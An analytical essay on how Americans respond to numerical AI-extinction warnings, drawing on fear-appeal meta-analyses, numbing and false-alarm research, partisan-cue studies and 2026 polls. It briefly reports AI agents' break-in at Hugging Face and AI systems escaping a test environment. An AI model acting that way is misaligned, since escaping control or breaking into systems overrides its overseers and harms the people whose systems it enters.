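In this model, a listener first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who thinks they can avert the danger tries to, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If they think it is too late for them, they try to control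 the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

Witte's "critical point" is the moment when the threat outweighs the listener's confidence in the remedy. People who are sure of the remedy never reach it, so a more frightening message makes them more willing to act. People with no confidence in the remedy reach it at once. Those in between become more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems insurmountable and they give up. If this is right, raising a stated probability from 10% to 50% could lead one listener to act and another to give up, depending on what each thinks can be done.

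The model also covers people who never become afraid. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded. They underestimated how serious radon was and believed their own homes had less of it than average.

Extinction by AI is nearly the opposite of radon. Witte lists nuclear fallout among the hazards that people find very threatening but feel unable to control, and AI extinction probably belongs in the same group. Witte also thinks risk messages often go wrong because they don't tell people what to do. Hubinger's statement, as quoted in news reports, includes a probability, a loss and a time span, but no remedy.

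People may want to know how they would be protected from a disaster more than how likely it is. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, European governments gave assurances that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations in which an average of 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

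The model fits personal health better than politics, though. Witte counts angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial. That would make sense for one person's cancer, which protest can't treat. But ordinary people can't make AI systems safe themselves, and protest may be one of the few useful things they can do. A researcher who scored it as avoidance would mistake an attempt to reduce the danger for a way of avoiding it.

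### What the fear experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages were more persuasive by an average of 0.29 standard deviations.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. Some features did make them more effective:

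| Message | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-off action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses both severity and the listener's own risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |

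The upper rows support the milder half of Witte's model, that assurance helps. Messages without it still had a positive effect on average. However, all of these messages recommended an action, including those behind the 0.21 effect. A statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, with no recommendation, might do less.

The row on the listener's own risk is about whether a message applies the risk to the listener, not about the probability it states. In one of the studies, on breast cancer, the stronger and weaker messages both said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, but only the stronger one added "You also run that risk!"

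In the 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message was no more persuasive than the moderate one (d = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that past a certain level, more fear adds nothing to a message's effect. Making an already alarming warning more frightening may therefore achieve little, although this comparison does not test the effect of changing a stated probability.

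Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on Witte's critical point. In one of the larger ones, by Wong and Cappella in 2009, a threat had no effect on intentions when confidence in the remedy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81), as the model predicts. But a 1966 experiment by Chu compared high with moderate fear at three levels of efficacy. At low efficacy, where the model predicts that people will give up, high fear changed behaviour much more than moderate fear did (d = 1.06).

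The strictest evidence on behaviour favours Witte. *Threatening communication* (2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Six studies can't settle the matter, but they are a reason to doubt that a frightening message with no remedy changes what people do, even if it changes what they say. Researchers also measure behaviour less than any other outcome. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that recorded it. In that study, a flipchart with a fear message led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without one.

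The effect of a warning also depends on which assurance comes with it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when messages said the recommended action works and 0.18 when they said nothing about whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the action made no difference. For AI, this suggests that a campaigner should explain how a safety law would lower the risk before explaining how easy it is to write to a representative. The evidence is mostly indirect, since only one experiment varied the two kinds of assurance separately.

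The same analysis gives a reason to expect fear messages to have less effect in politics than in medicine. About 80% of the messages concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for the eleven comparisons on the environment or society, the category closest to AI. Eleven comparisons are few, though, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

#### Does mentioning death put people off?

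Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame the poor ranking of extinction messages on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. They expect most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested predictions from that theory about how mentioning death would work with different kinds of advice and after a delay, and the data supported none of them. Messages that mentioned death still persuaded people, but when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the effect was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than comparing the effects directly, which gives a p-value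 of about 0.02.

Mentioning death may therefore weaken a warning, although the two sets of studies also differed in topic and audience. Neither a weaker effect nor extinction's last place in a forced ranking shows that people dismiss such warnings.

### Why a higher number can make caution seem pointless

A fatalist believes the warning but does nothing, because they expect the harm to come anyway. They may not be especially afraid. The best-known experimental example comes from Akesson and colleagues, who ran an online study about how contagious COVID-19 is, with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, early in the pandemic.

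Akesson and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw the low end of expert estimates of how infectious the virus was, another saw the high end, and a control group saw neither. People greatly overestimated infectiousness, and the expert figures only partly corrected their beliefs. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, which Akesson and colleagues call the "fatalism effect". They estimate that even small changes in such beliefs could save lives worth billions of dollars, though the experiment recorded only what people said they would do.

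This response can make sense. Suppose someone expects 20 encounters in a month, each with the same chance of infection, and considers cutting them to ten. The risk builds up over encounters as a yearly risk does over decades.

| Chance of infection per encounter | Risk with 20 encounters | Risk with 10 encounters | Gain from cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 9 points |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
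| 20% | 99% | 89% | 10 points |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 99% | Less than 1 point |

As the virus becomes more contagious, staying home at first protects people more, and then it hardly protects them at all. Someone who learns that the chance is 5% and not 1% has a better reason to stay home, while someone who learns that it is 40% and not 20% might as well go out, as far as their own health is concerned. Akesson and colleagues' participants had exaggerated beliefs, which probably put many of them on the part of the curve where more contagion means less reason for caution. A higher number might have made people more careful if they had started with low estimates. (The sum also leaves out the protection of others, which is a reason to stay home at any of these levels.)

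The AI equivalent is the argument that restraining one company or country is useless because another will build the dangerous system. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.4%, and stopping five of them lowers it only to 92.2%. Cutting the chance of extinction by seven percentage points is an enormous benefit, but a listener might still conclude that regulation is hardly worth the trouble. That fatalism would be a mistake unless the remaining risk were practically certain.

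Whether a very high probability makes listeners fatalistic may depend on whether the speaker attaches conditions to it. Yampolskiy states his 99% without conditions, so a listener could conclude that nothing will help, although the figure could equally describe what happens if nobody intervenes. Williams's 70% is for a world without regulation, which leaves open the possibility that regulation would reduce the risk.

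People can also become both less hopeful and more willing to act, as viewers of *The Day After* did. Duty or anger may have motivated some of them. The COVID-19 result may therefore not apply to political action, where people don't always calculate what their own contribution will achieve.

### When the death toll outgrows the feeling

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that feelings don't keep pace with the number of deaths. If feeling grew with the logarithm of the death toll, for example, the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion would feel no bigger than the step from one death to ten. A stronger version is that compassion shrinks as the number of victims rises.

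Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called the weaker version "psychophysical numbing". In two studies, people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. For instance, they preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. In a third study, when a disease threatened more people, participants thought a treatment had to save many more lives to deserve the same funding.

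These answers show only that people attend to proportions, which they could do without feeling any less. This habit would still matter for AI policy. In a population of 8 billion, a law that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, but someone who thinks in proportions would see it as solving only a tenth of the problem.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies. Three attempts at the first study found the opposite effect, which Ziano and colleagues call sensitization. Participants valued saving the same number of lives more when more lives were at risk. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

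The related finding that a single identifiable victim attracts more money than victims described by statistics has held up less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, argued that this happens because people give out of spontaneous feeling. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a 2024 replication by Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect. The type of victim explained almost none of the variation in people's responses, with an upper estimate of about 0.3%.

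Numbing is therefore plausible, but the experimental support for it is unreliable. It also fits p(doom) imperfectly, because Slovic's account is about how people respond as the number of victims changes. People who disagree about AI extinction usually agree that everyone would die and disagree about how likely that is. They may well react similarly to a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction, but the experiments on numbing didn't test that.

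### Repeated warnings and missed deadlines

Feeling can also weaken because people have heard the same warning too often, which is usually called fatigue. Here the size of the harm stays the same and the number of warnings changes. Three small experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared one exposure to a frightening message with several:

| Experiment | Effect after one exposure | After two | After three or an unspecified number |
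|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (1969) | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |
| Kirscht and Haefner (1973) | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) | −0.99 | – | −1.23 |

In all three, the message did worse with repetition. But each condition had between 27 and 60 people. Pooled, the results put the loss from repetition at about 0.27 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain it. (Skilbeck and colleagues' frightening message did much worse than its comparison even when people saw it once, which shows how far a single study can stray from the average.)

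Warnings that prove false may do more damage than warnings that merely recur. Tornadoes are a good test because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

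Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took protective action. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are a better measure than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, so it is still unclear whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings.

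Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They worry that such failed predictions damage scientists' credibility. Their count can't show whether the public noticed the failures or trusts scientists less because of them.

With a stated probability, listeners can work out how much a quiet decade should count against the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Hubinger's 10% is right and that there is no risk at all. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's confidence in the 10% should fall only slightly:

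0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

For Williams's 70% within three years, the same calculation gives 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23%, so survival would be strong evidence against the estimate. That holds only if governments hadn't regulated AI and companies hadn't slowed down together, because the estimate assumed that neither would happen. Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" includes no probability to use in such a calculation. Many people would presumably still count it as a failed prediction in 2031, even though Coxon said only that it could happen.

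Extinction warnings are also harder for the public to learn to trust than tornado warnings. When a tornado follows a warning, the survivors learn to trust the next one. But anyone who lives to see an extinction deadline will see it pass without an extinction, so the public can accumulate only apparent false alarms. Smaller incidents that experts predicted could make up for some of this, if people connect them with the original warnings.

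### How to recognise numbing about AI

Widespread belief that extinction is likely, combined with a low priority for AI, fits numbing, but it fits several other explanations equally well. Each would leave a different mark:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Numbing | People feel no worse when the stated harm grows, or feel less with each warning, while their estimates stay the same |
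| Distance in time | AI rises in priority when the same danger has an earlier date |
| Powerlessness | AI rises in priority when people learn of a measure that would work |
| Loose survey answers | Fewer people call extinction likely when they have to give a number or a date |

Far fewer people in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll expected extinction within ten years than within fifty, which is some evidence that people's answers are imprecise. Some of the voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll probably had no particular period in mind and would call it less likely within the next decade.

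Distance in time looks weaker as an explanation. In UC Merced's study of job losses, an earlier date did not raise worry more than a later one. The fear experiments indirectly support powerlessness as an explanation, since messages were more effective when they said that the recommended action works. But participants in those experiments did not have to rank AI against rent and medical bills.

Many of Engagious's participants were horrified to learn that AI systems had escaped from a test environment, which is some evidence against numbing. But the escape was news to most of them, so their reaction shows that a new event can still alarm people and leaves open whether repeated warnings about extinction still alarm them.

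Trippenbach and colleagues point to three years of prominent warnings during which concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% in various polls. This doesn't show fatigue either, because the polls measure the level of concern, while fatigue is a fall in how much each new warning adds to it. Concern could stay level because the warnings never moved anyone, because each one raised worry for only a few days, or because reassuring news cancelled them out. Concern in response to YouGov's question about the end of the human race also fell slightly during 2023 and rose during 2025, which doesn't look like a steady loss of interest.

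Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts and others gave people their warnings in a single sitting, so their AI experiments can't separate these possibilities. A better experiment would give some people eight weekly warnings, some one and some none, then give everyone the same warning at the end of two months. Researchers would record each person's estimate and feelings just before and just after that final warning. Most of a statistic's effect fades within a day as people forget it, so researchers who waited a week to survey people could mistake forgetting for numbness.

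If the final warning raised estimates equally in all groups but caused less worry among people who had heard eight warnings, that would count as numbing. If it changed neither their estimates nor their feelings, they might have stopped listening or already believed it.

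## Whether the warnings divide people by party

People may also react to the politics of a warning. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. People could then discount Hubinger's 10% because they trust Trump, or accept it because they distrust him, for reasons unrelated to AI itself. If enough people react this way, the same stated probability can raise estimates in one party and lower them in the other.

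### Party cues and group-protective reasoning

Few people have time to study AI safety, so many adopt the views of politicians they trust. Political scientists call the signals they follow party cues. In experiments published by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in 2003, American students judged either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one when the plans had no party labels, but when labels were added, students backed whichever plan their party supported and denied that the label had influenced them.

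In group-protective reasoning, people judge evidence by what it implies for their group, even if no leader has spoken. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that this can serve a person well. One person's opinion about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate, but stating it signals which group they belong to, and voicing one their group rejects can lose them friends or customers.

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested something close to this in 2014 by giving Americans the same projection of global warming with different remedies. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the projection when the remedy was free-market innovation, compared with 22% when it was government regulation. Since the projection was identical, Republicans were reacting to the proposed remedy.

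The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If voters follow party cues, a gap between the parties should open once their leaders disagree in public and voters notice. If voters protect their group, Republicans might doubt the danger as soon as regulation seems to be the remedy, whatever their leaders think.

#### When a number widens the gap

A stated probability brings people's beliefs closer together if they all give it the same weight. If every listener moves 30% of the way toward the number, for instance, the gap between any two of them shrinks by 30%. The number can push groups apart only if they give it different weights.

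Suppose Democrats start at 15% and Republicans at 12%, and Democrats give a speaker a weight of 0.4 while Republicans give the same speaker 0.1.

| Stated probability | Democrats afterwards | Republicans afterwards | Gap (3 points before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11.8% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 29% | 15.8% | 13.2 points |

The difference in trust matters much more when the stated number is far from what both groups already believe than when it is close. By this reasoning, Williams's 70% is more likely to divide the public than Hubinger's 10%.

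#### Whether skill with numbers protects people

Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 Americans a test of numeracy and then the results of an invented study. For some participants, the study was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
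| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than those who didn't (75% compared with 84%), but it is easy to conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as numbers of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had gone down or up. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the data sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

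Numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin-cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among the highly numerate, people whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people whose side the data contradicted. The gap was 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who can do the calculation tend to do it only when they dislike the answer that seems right at first.

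Connor, Sullivan and colleagues repeated the design in 2020 with 746 Western Europeans and data about immigration. They found the same political bias but no sign that it was stronger among more numerate people. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that someone who already believes gun bans cut crime has some reason to doubt a table that shows the opposite, whichever party they belong to. In three studies that took such prior beliefs into account, political identity still affected people's answers, but it did not have a larger effect on more sophisticated thinkers, who instead relied more on their prior beliefs.

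Partisan bias is fairly well established, but the claim that skill with numbers makes it worse is doubtful. Teaching people to read probabilities could therefore help them understand a warning about AI without reducing the disagreement between parties.

### How climate change became partisan

In the United States, climate change initially drew concern from both parties. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in the 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about two-fifths of Republicans said so.

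The scientists' stated confidence rose over the same period. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" (a chance above 66%) that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely" (above 90%). The parties still moved apart, mostly because Democrats became more convinced.

The timing suggests that party cues mattered. In autumn 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Opinion overall barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later argued, from decades of news coverage, that Republican voters were largely reacting against prominent Democrats, who appeared in climate stories far more often than sceptical Republicans did.

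If they are right, a politician's endorsement of the warnings can divide people as much as a denial. Two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" on AI until there were rules. A Republican who hears the warning mainly from Democratic senators may come to see it as a Democratic position.

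Party cues on AI have been less clear than those on climate, though. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* (2026) described Republican leaders at odds with one another, with Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposing Trump's attempts to override state AI laws. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome here". Voters also didn't clearly favour either party on the issue. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error.

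### Questions asked more than once

Polls can show whether the parties are moving apart on AI only if the pollster repeats the same question. YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes several questions asked in interviews from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July. Both rounds ended at least seven weeks before Coxon's post.

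| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, 2023 and September 2026) | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | From 3 points (conservatives higher) to 17 (liberals higher) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | From 24 points to 22 |
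| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | From 18 points to 15 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats 45%, Republicans 38% | Democrats 41%, Republicans 36% | From 7 points to 5 |

Fear of extinction was the only measure in the table that divided liberals and conservatives. The gap arose because liberals became far more worried, while conservatives' worry did not change. The pattern on climate is similar. This counts against the idea that the warnings provoked a backlash among conservatives, since a backlash would have lowered their worry.

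In spring and early summer, by contrast, opinion in both parties moved in the same direction. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, a change too large to be due to chance. The smaller changes could easily be noise, since each survey included only about 510 Republicans.

YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is the best evidence of polarization over AI, but it is weak evidence that the September warnings caused the polarization. The two readings are three years apart, and YouGov had already found concern rising during 2025. Liberals and conservatives are also not quite the same groups as Democrats and Republicans. And because the question is about concern, liberals may now think extinction is more likely, or they may only feel worse about the same chance.

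### The polls of September 2026

Several polls followed Coxon's post within two weeks. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and Trump made the "hoax" remark partway through the interviews. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down that poll's results by 2024 presidential vote. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, ran on 15 and 16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September.

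The next table sets them beside polls from earlier in the year.

| Interviews (2026) | Relative to 8 September | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February–1 March (YouGov) | 27 weeks before | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 19–23 March (Quinnipiac University) | 24 weeks before | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
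| 19–23 March (Quinnipiac University) | 24 weeks before | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| 10–11 June (AI Policy Institute) | 13 weeks before | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| 13–15 September (Public First) | 5–7 days after | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| 15–16 September (*Trump and AI*) | 7–8 days after | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
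| 18–21 September (YouGov) | 10–13 days after | Risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats were more alarmed than Republicans both before and after Coxon's post, but the table does not show that the difference grew. Although the gap in the last column reaches 24 points after the warnings, the questions are all different, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In March, the same people answering the same Quinnipiac question were 21 points apart on being "very concerned" and only 11 apart on being at least somewhat concerned. The September polls fit that pattern, with a wide gap on "very serious" and a narrow one on "at least a moderate risk".

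Quinnipiac University asked two of the same questions in March and again from 24 to 27 September. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). So Americans' general view of AI hardly changed during a period of heavily publicised warnings, while their opposition to nearby data centres changed more.

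In both Quinnipiac polls, 38% were "very concerned", but the two figures are not directly comparable because the March question was about AI in general and the September question was about a threat to human survival.

The other two national polls from that period are useful mainly for their overall results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, a month after the post, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Bangor Daily News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the poll, reports that worries about AI cross party lines. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also from the Associated Press, reports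 that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

#### Too many causes at once

Even asking identical questions over time could not isolate the effect of Hubinger's number, because other events in the same period could also have changed opinion. During the summer, details emerged of the OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon resigned on the same day that Hubinger gave his ">10%", and Trump's remark followed within a week. Around the same time, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. On 29 September, Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves. Candidates in both parties were also campaigning against data centres in the midterm elections.

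A Democrat who became more worried in September may have been responding to the number, the resignation, the break-in or the president. Pollsters could have narrowed this down a little by asking people which of these they had heard about, though they would still have had to account for differences between people who follow AI news and people who don't.

#### Whether Republicans had noticed the cue

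*Trump and AI* gives limited evidence about the party cue, from one or two days after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Only 42% thought he put innovation before safety, while 28% thought the opposite and the rest didn't know.

The 73% of Republicans who put safety first may have knowingly disagreed with Trump, or they may have assumed that he agreed with them. If they assumed he agreed, some might adopt his position as it becomes better known, and the gap between the parties could widen.

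Small signs of a party cue appeared before September. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of the technology may have reassured some Republicans, which is plausible, but the poll can't show it. Younger voters, who lean left, also have a separate reason to be gloomy, the shortage of entry-level jobs.

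### Agreement on safeguards

People who disagree about the danger can still want the same protection. The AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026 found hardly any difference between the parties on most safeguards, and on some of them Republicans were keener:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should ensure someone addresses the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
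| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Federal testing for national security | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

With about 340 Republicans in the sample, a five-point difference is within the margin of error. The widest gap in the survey was 11 points on export controls, where Republicans wanted more government action than Democrats. This counts against group-protective reasoning as an explanation for Republican doubts about the danger. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study rejected a projection when they disliked the remedy, but most Republicans like these remedies.

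That poll came before the September warnings, but Quinnipiac's total suggests that the agreement continued after them. In late September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, and 9% were opposed. About a third of American adults are Republicans, so even if everyone who didn't support the standards had been Republican, about 58% of Republicans would have been in favour and about 27% opposed.

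The agreement between the parties is only partial. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development, a gap of 14 points. Annenberg found a gap of 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Part of that gap probably reflects opinions of the government, since the question is about its performance under a Republican president. The word "regulate" may also matter, since conservatives in Engagious's focus groups accepted specific interventions more readily than the general idea of more regulation.

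People who agree on a safeguard with no stated drawback might also divide once a drawback is stated. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI. Claims Journal points out that the poll doesn't make clear how people would rank that against safety. People can support an off switch without choosing between the two, but a pause would require them to choose.

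### An experiment on why AI had not yet polarized voters

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI divide people. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. About 3,300 read no statement, and the rest read one of three statements by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

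Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and which Change.org petition they would sign, if any. They could choose an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition, and a link at the end of the survey let them actually sign.

| Effect compared with reading nothing | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% without a statement) | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
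| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign any petition (45% without a statement) | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No clear effect |

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in the statements' effects by political ideology or country. The statements moved opinion in the expected directions and brought people's views closer together. The optimistic statement mainly changed the minds of pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly changed the minds of optimists, as the updating rule predicts when everyone gives a speaker some weight. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition.

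Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both polarization and people's willingness to mobilize. They suggest this is why politicians had left the subject alone, since an extreme position would have won few voters and nobody yet knew which voters would gain or lose from the technology.

Their results support a somewhat narrower conclusion. The pessimistic statement, the closest to a warning, did not reduce people's willingness to sign. And "polarization" in the study means the popularity of the two one-sided petitions relative to the balanced one, not a gap between parties. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. A follow-up about two months later with 2,991 of the participants found no remaining effect on their policy preferences.

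More important for the warnings of 2026, the politician in the statements had no name or party, so the experiment could only test how people respond without a party cue. The statements were also about jobs and gave no probabilities. The study is decent evidence that AI as a subject does not automatically set left against right, but it doesn't show what happens when Trump calls a risk a hoax. Its description of politicians as avoiding the subject was out of date by October 2026, when many candidates in both parties were campaigning against AI's expansion.

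### Marketing or confession

Listeners also judge a warning by what the speaker stands to gain. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's post, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. Critics see estimates like Hubinger's as a kind of advertising, because saying that a product might kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. Others treat them as admissions against interest, which courts sometimes accept second-hand on the theory that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them.

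The dispute matters because a warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that the danger is serious. The table shows what they should believe after a warning from a speaker who gains by warning people, and after one from a speaker who loses by it.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
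|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the warning | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Pays for the warning | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The percentages in the table are invented, but they illustrate why a warning from someone with something to lose should count for more. Coxon left before any equity vested, so marketing is a poor explanation for that post. It better explains a chief executive's warnings, although executives also risk lawsuits and stricter laws when they describe their product as a threat to humanity. A company leader may both sincerely fear the technology and notice that saying so attracts investors.

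In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This is the most direct evidence available on how people judge the motive for such warnings, but it concerns warnings that company leaders gave in words rather than numbers. People might have responded differently to a researcher's numerical estimate or to a resignation.

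People can believe the leaders are sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac found that 24% of adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. If the two polls reached similar people, at least a quarter of the public distrusts these leaders but thinks they mean what they say about extinction. These people may believe the fear is real but doubt the leaders' judgement or their promises of safety.

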